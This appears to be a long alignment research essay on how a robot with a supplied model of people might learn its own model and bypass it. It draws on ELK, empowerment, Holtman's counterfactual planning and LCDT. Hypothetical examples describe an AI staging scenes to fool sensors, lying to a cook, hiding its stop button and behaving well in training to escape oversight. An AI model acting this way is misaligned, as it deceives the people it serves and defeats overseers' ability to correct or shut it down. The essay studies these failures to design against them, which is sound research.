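The second premise, that training favours better prediction, holds only for what the training scores. A robot built like DreamerV3 has to reconstruct what it observes, so every mistake about where the cook's hand will go is penalised. A plate-stacking robot built like MuZero would learn when she tends to block the shelf, but it might learn nothing about her moods. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.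 The robot could therefore plan with a second model that predicts the cook's movements very well but contains almost nothing about her welfare.

Strictly speaking, the third premise is false. A network has limited capacity, and many training methods favour simpler solutions, both of which count against learning a second model. Where the supplied model already predicts well, a second one also has little error left to reduce. But the penalty for the extra complexity is fixed, while the reduction in error accumulates with each observation. Suppose the penalty equals 10,000 nats of prediction error, and the second model reduces error by 0.05 nats per observation. The total reduction then matches the penalty after 200,000 observations. If the robot makes one prediction a second about the cook, that takes about 56 hours in her company.

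The design also requires part of the second model, because the supplied model gets its data about the cook from learned patterns. Once the robot has patterns that track her position, gaze and grip, it needs only a little more learning to predict her next movement directly from them. The robot could gradually come to rely on these patterns for more of its predictions, so there may be no moment at which a separate model of people appears.

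### Predicting well and planning well

Programmers have more control over the fourth premise than over the others, because they could make the planner take every prediction about people from the supplied model. But the value function also learns from experience, and it can use any pattern in the world-model. If the cook often slips on wet floors and the robot then loses time, the value function can learn to give a low score to mopping while she is nearby, whatever the supplied model predicts. The planner would then be using learned knowledge about her through the value estimates.

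Better predictions also don't always lead to better plans. A planner has to predict several steps ahead, feeding each prediction into the next. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one of two options is more likely to give a reward until the odds reverse halfway through. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat her last choice will be right on most turns, because people switch only occasionally. When run on its own predictions, it tends to pick the same option for the rest of the game. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted individual choices well, but in some runs it never adapted to the reversal. Ordinary Llama behaved more like the simulated player that had produced the data.

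The evidence on this is mixed. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own choices in a game about when to explore and when to settle, and found that it earned and explored about as much as people do. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not change its behaviour when it had more turns left. The two teams measured different things, so both results may be correct. A robot that planned with such a model could correctly predict what the cook will do in the next second but not what she will do over the next ten minutes.

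*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) shows how a robot with a hand-written model of people can perform better even when the model is inaccurate. The study simulated a robot car on a three-lane road with trucks blocking two of the lanes ahead. To do well, the car had to merge in front of a human driver in the third lane, who would slow down to make room. One version of the robot had a hand-written theory of mind, which assumed that drivers weigh goals such as avoiding collisions and making progress, and it had to learn only the weights. Another version used a neural network to predict the driver without any such assumption.

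Both versions first learned from a driver alone on the road. The robot with the hand-written theory merged successfully from the start, because its model already implied that a driver would brake to avoid a crash. The other robot had seen no driver react to anything, so it predicted no reaction and waited for the driver to pass. It therefore never saw a driver make room, and collecting more data this way didn't help. It caught up only after the researchers showed it what happened when a robot merged, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

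Swamy and colleagues then made the hand-written theory wrong in various ways. In one version, the simulated driver aggressively tried to stay ahead of the robot, but the theory predicted that he would slow down. The robot therefore merged in front of him and earned more reward than the other, more cautious robot. The planner looked only a few steps ahead, and the wrong prediction happened to compensate for this. An agent that chose models by reward would have kept the less accurate one here.

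That was largely luck, and all the drivers were simulated. Swamy and colleagues expected the learned predictor to usually perform better, given enough data of the right kind. Still, their experiment suggests that hand-written structure can lead an agent into situations it would never have tried from its own data, and can make the first attempts safer when failure would hurt someone.

### A theorem about capable agents

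The comparisons so far concern particular programs. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to reliably reach a wide range of goals must have learned how its surroundings respond to its actions, no matter how it was built or trained.

They consider goals that consist of steps in sequence, such as finding an engineer and then alerting her. Let $n$ be the greatest number of steps the agent can handle, and let $\delta$ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal 90 per cent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent reaches it at least 81 per cent of the time. Now let $P$ be the true probability that an action in a given situation has a given result. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can work out an estimate $\hat P$ whose error is at most

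$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, an observer offers the agent pairs of goals that it can't achieve together and records which one it pursues. Suppose a cupboard door sticks, and a robot can aim for the door to open either on at most three of its next ten pulls or on more than three. A competent robot aims for the more likely result. If the observer moves the dividing line from three to four to five, the point at which the robot changes its choice reveals roughly how often the door opens, which is information the robot needs to choose well.

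The same reasoning applies if we replace the door with a person. Suppose the cook steps aside half the time when the robot approaches, and $\delta$ is 0.1. If the robot can handle goals of 11 steps, the probability estimated from its choices is off by at most 0.24. If it can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07. The longer the plans the robot can carry out around her, the more accurately it must have learned how she responds. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the researchers could still recover an accurate model on average.

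The theorem requires the robot to have accurate information about the cook's responses, but that information may come from any source, including the supplied model if it is accurate enough. The theorem therefore supports the bypass argument only when the supplied model is too inaccurate for the goals the robot can achieve, because the missing accuracy must then come from something the robot has learned. The theorem also does not show that the agent has a concept of a person, or that it plans with the model that an observer can extract. Richens and colleagues state the second limit.

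Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not know any of the probabilities if it pursues only immediate results. A far-sighted agent may also miss rare events. If the cook faints on one day in a hundred and the robot can handle 101 steps, the formula allows an error of 0.015, which is larger than her 0.01 chance of fainting. The robot could be highly capable and still act as if she never fainted. Rare events like this are often when a person most needs help.

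The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything, that the rules never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The cook doesn't fit these assumptions, because the agent can't observe all her thoughts, she learns from experience, and her death would be irreversible. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment. The other two assumptions remain idealisations, although counting the cook's memories as part of the state partly handles learning.

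### How strange the second model would be

Bypassing the hand-specified human model would matter less if the learner's own model divided the world into much the same concepts as people do. Jacob Cannell, who expects advanced AI to be roughly a virtual brain, argues that it would. A critic had listed other ways to understand people: as systems that keep their oxygen and vitamins in balance, as collections of atoms obeying physics, as one organism called society, or as agents whose bodies include their clothes and telephones. Cannell replied that people formulate these ideas in language, and that brains do not model other minds this way, since empathy existed long before anyone had such ideas. If artificial networks resemble brains, he expects them to model people much as brains do.

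The critic answered that such models need no language, because using one feels like perceiving the world. The critic added that evolution shaped the human understanding of minds to suit our ancestors' needs. A system trained in a different environment, or with a method that relied more on memorising, could arrive at a different understanding. The robot might lack whole dimensions of what people care about, or draw distinctions that nobody else would make.

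By the end, the critic granted that an AI raised in something like our ancestral environment would probably draw the boundary around a person roughly where we do, and Cannell granted that giving an AI an accurate model of human motives might be difficult. Their remaining disagreement depends largely on how brain-like the AI is, and neither offered an experiment to settle it.

A weaker claim than Cannell's is that different learners develop similar concepts because they learn about the same world. Centaur provides some evidence for this. Its makers used its internal activity to predict brain scans of people playing a decision game and reading sentences. Further training on human choices improved these predictions, although it included no brain data. Centaur also correctly predicted people's moves in economic games 64 per cent of the time but an artificial player's only 35 per cent of the time,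 and people show a similar pattern.

This is weak evidence about a robot that learns through a camera. Llama learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and Centaur then learned from human choices, so neither arrived at its concepts independently of people. Predicting a brain scan from a network's activity also shows only that the two share some information, not that they divide the world into the same things. But in other tests, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

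The theorem gives a firmer reason to expect that different agents' predictions will largely agree. Two agents that can carry out long plans in the same kitchen must both have roughly correct information about what follows from their actions. They may still explain events differently, because, as Richens and colleagues note, an agent can handle every goal perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. For example, a robot may know that the cook's grimace and her pain occur together without representing the grimace as a result of the pain.

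Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes it even less certain that two robots would agree about what the cook wants. Both could correctly predict every cigarette she will light this week, while one represents her as enjoying them and the other represents her as struggling to quit.

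## What the agent ends up wanting when it has two models of people

A robot that uses its own learned model to predict what the cook will do may still have a reason to help her. The hand-specified model can both predict what people will do and score how well they are faring. A better learned model replaces it only for prediction. What happens to the scoring depends on how the programmers designed the system.

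Designers could connect the supplied model of people to the robot in at least three ways. The model could score the robot's actual camera and microphone input. It could score the futures that the planner imagines, which are made up of the robot's own learned patterns. Or it could score events for a while, until the value function learns to estimate those scores from the learned patterns and the planner can use the estimates instead.

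Suppose the cook has just burned her hand. The robot can lead her to the tap and hold the burn under cold water, which helps but makes her wince and complain. It can wrap the hand in a clean bandage without cooling it, point the camera at the bandage and play a recording of her saying thank you. Or it can keep stacking plates. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Help | Stage a scene | Ignore her |
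|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| True effect on her welfare | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| Supplied model's score from sensor data | 6 | 9 | −5 |
| Total the programmers intend | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Total if the model scores sensor data | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Total if it scores imagined futures but no learned pattern feeds it | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The programmers intend the robot to add her true welfare to the task reward, and by that standard it should help.

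### Scoring the sensor data

If the supplied model scores sensor data, the robot stages the scene. To do this, it only has to predict the score, and never has to plan with the supplied model. Its second model improves that prediction because it covers both how the cook will feel and how she will look on camera. The robot still takes her into account, because ignoring her would lower its score by 5. But its goal is now the score, and the plan with the highest score leaves her burn untreated.

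No value of $w$, the weight on people's welfare, makes the robot help her in this example. Helping earns $2 + 6w$, staging earns $1 + 9w$ and ignoring her earns $7 - 5w$. If $w$ is below about 0.43, the robot ignores her, and above that, it stages the scene. A better sensor would do more good. If a second camera brought the score for staging below 7, the robot would help, at least until it found a scene that fooled both cameras.

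Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analyse the same gap between a good outcome and one that looks good in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage people would approve of. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. Christiano and colleagues favour having many sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough AI might fool them all.

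They would rather get the information from the AI. It must represent the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't predict the footage correctly. So developers could train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But people can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, and two very different reporters would fit those cases. A "direct translator" converts the AI's information into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two disagree only when the footage fools people, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If people sometimes label the easy cases wrongly, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does, because it reproduces their mistakes.

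The kitchen programmers could likewise train a reporter to say whether the burn is healing, and give the supplied model the reporter's answers instead of raw sensor data. But a human simulator needs a description of what people conclude from what they see. A hand-specified human model may contain one, so supplying it could make the wrong reporter easier to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals that use this dependence to test for human simulators. A human simulator has to do much the same computation as any program that predicts people, so developers could look for similarities between the reporter and such a program. They might use the supplied model for the comparison, but the test could miss a simulator that used the robot's own, very different model of people.

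### Scoring imagined futures

If the supplied model correctly scores the futures the robot predicts, the robot gains nothing by staging a scene. Its prediction includes the untreated burn regardless of what the camera will show, so the totals are as intended and the robot helps.

But if no learned pattern feeds the supplied model's named inputs, such as "injury" and "pain", that model gives every plan the same score. The robot then stacks plates for a total of 7, even though it may be predicting her pain in great detail.

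A rough connection might be enough to make the robot help. Suppose the supplied model captures only a fraction $\lambda$ of each plan's effect on her. Helping then earns $2 + 10\lambda$ and ignoring her earns $7 - 5\lambda$, so the robot helps if $\lambda$ is more than a third. A smaller injury or a more rewarding chore would require a better connection.

The information may be there even when no single pattern matches the name. In the vault example, the owner thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The AI may have no variable for these possibilities and instead use a separate variable to record what is at each point in space. A short program could go through the points, find the diamond and report which of the owner's descriptions applies, but someone has to find that program. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification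 (an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing) and consider solving it a crucial part of getting honest answers from an AI.

The connection can also break later, as it did when the robot's patterns for the cook began responding to her apron. The robot might replace its single pattern for her pain with separate ones for damaged skin, tense muscles and sharp cries. The old pattern, still wired to the "pain" input, could then start responding to steam, and the robot would try to keep the kettle from boiling.

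Byrnes worries about such changes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he calls them ontological shifts. He thinks careful philosophical reflection could be enough to cause severe ones, even without new technology. He quotes Wei Dai, who wrote in 2012 that losing faith in God is a mild change of ontology, since people and ordinary matter remain. Replacing them all with microscopic particles is a much bigger change. A hand-written model that refers to "people" could probably still work if the agent stopped believing in God, but if the agent came to see the world as only particles, somebody would have to work out again which particles make up the cook.

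### Learning a value estimate from past scores

If the supplied model's past scores have trained a value estimate, the robot's choice depends on which learned patterns the estimate responds to. Let $r$ stand for how much the cook really recovers and $a$ for how much she appears to. On ordinary days the two have always been equal, so the past scores fit any estimate of the form

$$\hat V = k\,r + (1-k)\,a,$$

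where $k$ is between 0 and 1. The burn is the first occasion on which they differ. With the welfare figures from the table as $r$ and the sensor scores as $a$, helping earns $8 + 4k$, staging earns $10 - 9k$ and ignoring her earns 2. The robot helps if $k$ is above 2/13, or about 0.15, and otherwise stages the scene.

The past scores don't determine $k$. It depends on details such as which patterns the robot learned first and how the training method divides credit between patterns that occur together. The estimate might not even have this form. If all her earlier injuries were cuts, the estimate may have come to respond to blood, in which case it gives a burn no weight and the robot stacks plates. So the robot could choose any of the three plans, depending on how the estimate generalises.

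Byrnes gives a reason to expect a low $k$. He argues that an AI learning to win a person's approval would probably learn to come across as honest before it learned to be honest. How the AI comes across affects the person's immediate reaction, so an algorithm that learns by prediction learns this sooner. By the same reasoning, the robot would first learn what makes the cook look well, and only later what makes her well.

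The programmers also have to decide whether to keep training the estimate. If they do, the robot receives the high score each time it tries a staged scene, and $k$ falls towards 0. If they stop while $k$ is still high, the robot's patterns go on changing until the estimate no longer responds to the cook's recovery. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". He finds both options intuitively unacceptable and says he has repeatedly ruled out one and then the other. He now leans towards continued training, because people already work that way, and hopes that an AI with foresight would protect the values it has. A robot that cared about the cook's recovery could avoid staged scenes because it foresaw that the reward would change what it wanted. But $k$ would have to start high enough for the robot to care.

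### Rewarding pleasure

Even if the wiring works, the programmers have to decide what the supplied model should measure, and they might choose pleasure. Byrnes argues that an AI with a reward for other people's pleasure and nothing to balance it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with whatever feels the most pleasure. It could do this without misunderstanding anyone. If the robot correctly predicts that a drip would give the cook more pleasure than dinner with her friends, the drip gets the higher score. Byrnes grants that worse futures are possible, but he thinks the vast majority of people would want something else, such as friendship, adventure and the freedom to go on living a normal life.

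People who sympathise with their friends don't usually drug them. Byrnes attributes this to another drive, a reward for other people's approval, which he thinks gives rise to pride, social norms and respect for what others want. He would like an AI to have both drives, but he fears that an AI that wanted people to feel bliss and also followed social norms might gradually shift those norms until people accepted being drugged.

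He argues both sides in a dialogue with himself. The optimist replies that an AI that valued norms would notice the drift and object to it. The optimist adds that a very strong reward for pleasure would overwhelm everything else and a very weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should do some good without taking over. The pessimist accepts this, though not as an airtight argument, and points out that nobody knows the right strength.

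### Rewarding what people want

If the robot earned reward for giving the cook what she wants, it wouldn't put her on the drip unless she wanted it. But it can be wrong about her wants, and it can change them.

The obvious remedy, letting the robot advise the cook but not manipulate her, requires a definition that separates the two. Byrnes looked for one in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) and found none he could use. Max Harms, for example, had proposed penalising an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been had the AI done nothing. Harms offered this only as a stopgap, because it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. If "values" includes everyday wants, the robot would be penalised for telling the cook that her fish has gone off, since she would no longer want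 to eat it.

Another standard is what she would conclude for herself after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. The robot would be advising her if it moved her towards those conclusions and manipulating her if it moved her away. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he doesn't know what reward function would give an AI such an abstract aim.

The robot might instead give her information without caring what she ends up wanting. Byrnes objects that nobody can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and looks for a better explanation. The teacher is therefore trying to change the student's beliefs, and changing someone's beliefs often changes what they want.

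### Rewarding a range of options

Some researchers would avoid pleasure and preferences altogether and reward an AI for increasing what people are able to do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, applied this idea, known as empowerment, to assistants. They define a person's empowerment in situation $s$ as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p}\; I(A; S_T \mid s),$$

where $A$ is a sequence of her actions and $S_T$ is the situation $T$ steps later. The mutual information $I$ measures how much her actions reveal about the result, and $p$ ranges over all the ways she might choose them. When every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations she can bring about. If the cook can reach four rooms, she has 2 bits of empowerment. If the robot clears a doorway and she can reach eight, she has 3.

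This requires a much less detailed human model, which must specify the actions available to a person but not what she wants or what mistakes she makes. The robot still has to recognise her and her actions, so the grounding problem remains.

Du and colleagues first tested empowerment in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a person who was trying to reach a goal. Only the assistant could move the blocks, and it couldn't see the goal. They compared empowerment with goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the goal from the person's moves. The results below are from 100 trials in which the person started in the centre with a block on each side.

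| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistant that used goal inference failed when it put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing more from their moves. The assistant that used empowerment avoided this mistake but took longer, because it cleared space in general instead of clearing a path to the goal.

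Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander with an assistant that could change their controls. The assistant earned reward for successful landings, but couldn't see where the pad was. When it also earned a small bonus for empowerment, the players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the bonus. To save computing time, the researchers estimated empowerment by how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random continuations. The bonus made the assistant steady the craft, which gave the players more time to steer. When the bonus was too large, the assistant overrode the players and hovered, because a lander in the air has more options than one on the ground.

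*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaced this with "effective empowerment". It measures how much the person's actual choices affect the future, instead of how much her best possible range of choices could. The assistant earns more reward when knowing what she just did makes later events easier to predict. The researchers tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program trained to imitate human players in the person's place. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

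| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Du's method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In one kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Following the partner's lead gave the partner's action more effect. In two of the three kitchens, an assistant that moved at random did better than the one that inferred rewards, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a good inference method would do. The study also included no real people.

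The same paper proves that effective empowerment places a lower limit on how well a person does by her own standards, averaged over what she might want. This guarantee requires a model of what people want, although the method itself doesn't. The proof assumes that she follows the noisy-rationality formula, that she can eventually reach every situation, and that her possible wants are spread evenly over all situations. Under the last assumption, the cook is as likely to want the kitchen on fire as to want dinner.

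### What empowerment leaves out

People often choose to have fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who have a child and so have fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximised the couple's options might try to stop them from having the child.

Effective empowerment would also reward the robot for keeping the cook undecided if she were trying to give up smoking. Suppose smoking and abstaining lead to clearly different futures. If she smokes on four occasions out of five, her choice carries 0.72 bits of information about what follows. If she wavers and smokes half the time, it carries 1 bit, and if she gives up completely, it carries none. Du's measure doesn't have this problem because it depends on what she could do, not on how often she does it. For the same reason, it wouldn't fall if the robot brainwashed her into wanting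 something else but left her options open.

The count also depends on what the robot can distinguish. If its learned patterns separate forty arrangements of the spice rack but not a contented evening from a lonely one, it will give her control over the spice rack but not over which kind of evening she has. The robot's second model therefore affects the reward even though the formula has no term for her wants.

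Later work has tried the idea with language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that writes the predictable parts of a computer program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. This is a modest and plausible use of empowerment, since few people want to type the predictable parts themselves. In a home with several people, however, empowering one person may restrict another. For example, a robot that clears the cook's path by pushing everything into the hall may trap the toddler in his room. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that an assistant trained to help one user could reduce a bystander's control over what happens next.

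Cannell made a much more ambitious case in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), arguing that many human values, even fun, come from the pursuit of empowerment. Elsewhere he acknowledged that an AI that aimed to empower people would want to keep them alive and wealthy but might not care enough about their pain. The robot might then choose a painful treatment that fully restored the cook's grip over a gentle one that left it slightly weaker.

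Byrnes has a more basic objection. He thinks people who talk about empowerment imagine a free will that starts chains of events and has no causes of its own. On this view, people are empowered when they get what they want through their own will, and manipulated when their actions trace back to someone else's. He considers this scientifically false, because everyone's decisions have causes. The better an AI can predict someone, the less sense it makes for the AI to ask whether a choice was really that person's own. He expects a very capable AI to see people much as someone balancing rocks sees the rocks, as things that respond predictably to pushes.

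This is an objection to the hope that the mathematical definitions capture what people care about, and the example of the brainwashed cook, who has all her options open, suggests that he is right to doubt that they do. The definitions themselves don't depend on free will, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

Cannell mentioned that people's desires can be manipulated, but thought that powerful AI systems would have to solve such problems for themselves anyway. Byrnes doubts that their solution would carry over to people. An AI that wants paperclips has a simple reason to protect that desire, since losing it would mean fewer paperclips. But a person may not yet know what she wants in the long run, and she objects to manipulation partly because it interferes with finding out.

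Byrnes also considers whether a false model of people might be good enough, since human helpers seem to manage with one. He compares it to the way the moon seems to follow you when you walk at night. Someone can see the moon this way and still plan lunar trajectories at NASA, because she uses a different model for that work. An AI could bypass its idea of manipulation in the same way. If it keeps that idea in a simple model of people but plans with a more accurate one, the idea will not restrain its plans. Byrnes adds that people who become good at influencing others tend to use the skill freely and call it inspiration or leadership.

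A reader of the post thought that a sound definition of what it means not to manipulate a person probably exists. The reader argued that a general intelligence has to break its problems into smaller ones, and that the parts working on these mustn't hijack one another. For instance, the part working on drying a sweater could take over the attention needed for getting to dinner on time. Any mind that works well must have some way of preventing this, and the reader guessed that the same principle would provide the definition. Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't have such separate parts, and that a person working on one step of a plan keeps the rest in the back of her mind. The reader answered that people lose sight of their larger goals all the time, but granted that the argument didn't show what the principle was.

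## Methods for making the agent use the supplied model

Koen Holtman told Byrnes that engineers routinely mix hand-written and learned parts, referring to causal graphs. The programmer fixes the layout of the nodes, which represent parts of the world, then writes some of the functions linking them by hand and has a program learn the others. Holtman attributed the neglect of this technique to fashion. He said theorists had come to distrust hand-coding, while people who build industrial robots and self-driving cars had never given it up.

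Byrnes thought Holtman meant an enormous graph with a node for everything from dowsing rods to infinite series, and that a general agent would still have to add unlabelled nodes to it. Holtman answered that his graphs are much coarser. A single node typically represents a huge part of the world at one moment, and the learned functions contain all the detail. If someone brings a new gadget into the kitchen, the agent doesn't need a new node for it, because the gadget is a detail within the node for the robot's surroundings.

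### Holtman's planning world

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), programmers draw a coarse graph called the planning world, and the agent takes whichever action does best there. They insert into the graph a learned function $L$, which predicts the next state of the agent's surroundings from the present state and the agent's action. The programmers can deliberately make the planning world differ from reality.

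Holtman's main example is a stop button. Suppose the kitchen robot has ten steps left, can stack one plate per step, and correctly expects the cook to press its stop button after the third step. Hiding the button would take the first two steps. If the robot plans with an accurate graph, it expects to stack 3 plates if it leaves the button alone and 8 if it hides it, so it hides it. In Holtman's planning world, pressing the button doesn't stop the robot, although the real button still works. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 plates and hiding it is worth 8, so the robot leaves it alone.

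In an earlier exchange, Byrnes wondered how anyone would find the node for "I get turned off" in a learned model. If programmers deleted that node, the agent might reinvent it, or might already have four unconnected ways of thinking about the same thing. Holtman's design avoids this problem because the programmers change only the part of the graph they drew themselves, so they never have to look inside $L$.

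For the same reason, the design doesn't prevent a second model of people. The cook is inside $L$. Holtman writes that the people in the planning world are always models made by the learning system, and one of his warnings depends on this. An agent that wants paperclips might consider threatening people until they help make paperclips. If $L$ predicts people's reactions correctly, the agent will see that its threats work better if it first blocks access to the stop button. He also allows that the planning world may be almost a black box, in which only the predicted sensor readings have a known meaning.

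The programmers could instead give the cook her own node, with a hand-written function. Holtman does something similar for a terminal through which people send the agent corrected reward functions. He splits the agent's surroundings into the terminal's signal, $I$, and everything else, $X$. But the terminal's atoms are still in $X$, so he needs further measures to stop the agent from taking it apart for scrap. The cook's body would also remain in $X$, and the learned function for $X$ could predict where her hand will go from where it is now, without using her node. To prevent this, the programmers would have to find the patterns in $X$ that represent her and remove them. Holtman's paper defines its agents mathematically and does not test one with a hand-written model of people.

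### An agent that ignores its influence on people

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi commented on Byrnes's post that building an LCDT agent looked like a case of the same problem. LCDT, short for "lonely causal decision theory", is a decision rule that aims to remove an agent's reasons to deceive. An ordinary causal planner considers all the effects of its action. As *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* explains, an LCDT agent first edits its causal graph by cutting the last link in every path from its action to a decision by any agent, including its own later decisions. It then plans as if its action could not change the probabilities of those decisions.

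Suppose the cook is blocking the shelf, and the robot can stack 5 extra plates if she leaves. The robot could tell her, falsely, that her telephone is ringing upstairs, which would take time worth half a plate. Her chance of leaving is 90 per cent if the robot lies and 20 per cent if it says nothing. An ordinary planner scores the lie at $0.9 \times 5 - 0.5 = 4$ and silence at $0.2 \times 5 = 1$, so it lies. An LCDT planner uses the same probability that she leaves for both options, say 30 per cent. It scores the lie at 1 and silence at 1.5, so it says nothing.

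The same cut removes the robot's reason to warn her about a hot pan, since it plans as if a warning couldn't change what she does. The post concedes that an LCDT agent could not even ask a person to open a door, and recommends using such agents to simulate what people would say or do rather than to act among people.

The post tests the rule on small decision problems worked out by hand. In one, an agent cannot tell whether it is still in training, where misbehaving earns 1 point and ends the run, or already in use, where misbehaving earns 4. An agent that plans ahead has a reason to behave well for a while in the hope of getting past training. The LCDT agent ignores any effect on its overseer and misbehaves immediately, so its developers can catch it during training.

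In all these problems, the diagram marks which nodes are agents' decisions. These labels determine which links the rule cuts, and according to the post, its guarantees disappear without them. If the robot predicts the cook through patterns for her gaze, her grip and her habits, and none of these is marked as an agent, the rule cuts nothing and the robot tells the lie. This would happen even if the graph also contained a node labelled "cook", as long as the prediction went through the other patterns. LCDT therefore can't prevent a second model, and it works only if somebody has already prevented one or has found and labelled it.

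LCDT tolerates some labelling errors better than a welfare reward does. If the robot mistakes a teddy bear for an agent, it plans as if it couldn't influence the bear, whereas a robot with a welfare reward would try to make the bear happy. The post suggests teaching an agent to copy people's habit of seeing agents everywhere, so it would label too many things as agents rather than too few. Holtman added that even imperfect labels would suppress some kinds of manipulation.

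A reader raised a different problem, which arises when an LCDT agent considers burning someone's kite. The agent's model holds the person's decisions fixed, so it still gives the person a one-in-three chance of moving the kite to the left after the kite is gone. Holtman thought the model would predict a person going through the motions with an invisible kite. He granted that such predictions could lead to strange or even dangerous decisions, but argued that some deliberate errors are worthwhile if they remove a dangerous incentive. Any method that makes an agent plan with an inaccurate model of people faces the same trade-off.

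### A small learned correction

Another approach has the agent learn only what the hand-written part can't express. Suppose the truth is $y = 3x$. The programmers write the part $kx$, where $k$ can be at most 2, and a network learns a correction to add to it. If the correction is unconstrained, every allowed $k$ can fit the data perfectly. With $k = 2$ the network learns $x$, with $k = 0$ it learns $3x$, and with $k = -5$ it learns $8x$. Training could therefore set $k$ to zero and bypass the hand-written part completely, with the network learning the whole function.

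Penalising the size of the correction fixes this. The size is $(3-k)|x|$, which is smallest at $k = 2$, so the hand-written part accounts for as much of $y$ as possible and the network supplies the remaining $x$. If the truth were $y = 1.5x$, the penalty would be smallest at $k = 1.5$, where the correction is zero.

Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, turned this idea into a general method called APHYNITY. They split the rule by which a system changes, $F$, into a physical part $F_p$ from a known family of equations and a learned part $F_a$, and solve

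$$\min_{F_p,\,F_a} \lVert F_a \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dX_t}{dt} = (F_p + F_a)(X_t)$$

for all the recorded data, where $X_t$ is the state of the system at time $t$. They prove that there is exactly one solution if every possible rule has a single nearest member in the family of hand-written equations. In the example, the family is every $kx$ with $k$ up to 2, and the member nearest to $3x$ is $2x$. In practice, the program minimises the size of the correction plus a penalty for prediction errors, and increases that penalty during training until the two parts together fit the data.

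Yin and colleagues tested the method on simulated pendulums, waves and reaction–diffusion systems, which describe how substances react and spread. For the pendulum, the hand-written equation included gravity but not friction, which the network had to supply. The combined models predicted almost as well as models with the complete physics. They also estimated the constants in the hand-written part, such as the pendulum's natural period, more accurately than fitting the incomplete equation alone did.

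With people, the correction may have to be large, and a penalty on its size can then give the wrong answer. For the cook who wants to quit smoking, a learned correction $g$ would have to do the work of the hand-written pull $h$. If $\Delta U$ is how much more she values smoking than abstaining, and $\beta$ is 1, the model has to satisfy

$$\Delta U + g = \ln \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39.$$

| What determines the split | $\Delta U$ | Correction $g$ |
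|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction, with any $\Delta U$ allowed | 1.39 | 0 |
| Smallest correction, with $\Delta U$ no greater than 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| What she really wants | −1 | 2.39 |

With the penalty alone, the robot uses the hand-written part to explain her habit as a desire to smoke. If the programmers rule that out, the robot concludes that she is indifferent. It reaches the right answer only if they tell it the value of $\Delta U$, and then the correction is more than twice as large as the hand-written part.

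The pendulum is easier because the effect of gravity depends on its angle and the effect of friction depends on its speed, and the two effects hardly overlap over a full swing. Removing friction from the equation doesn't much change the best estimate of gravity. But the effects of the cook's habit and her wants overlap completely.

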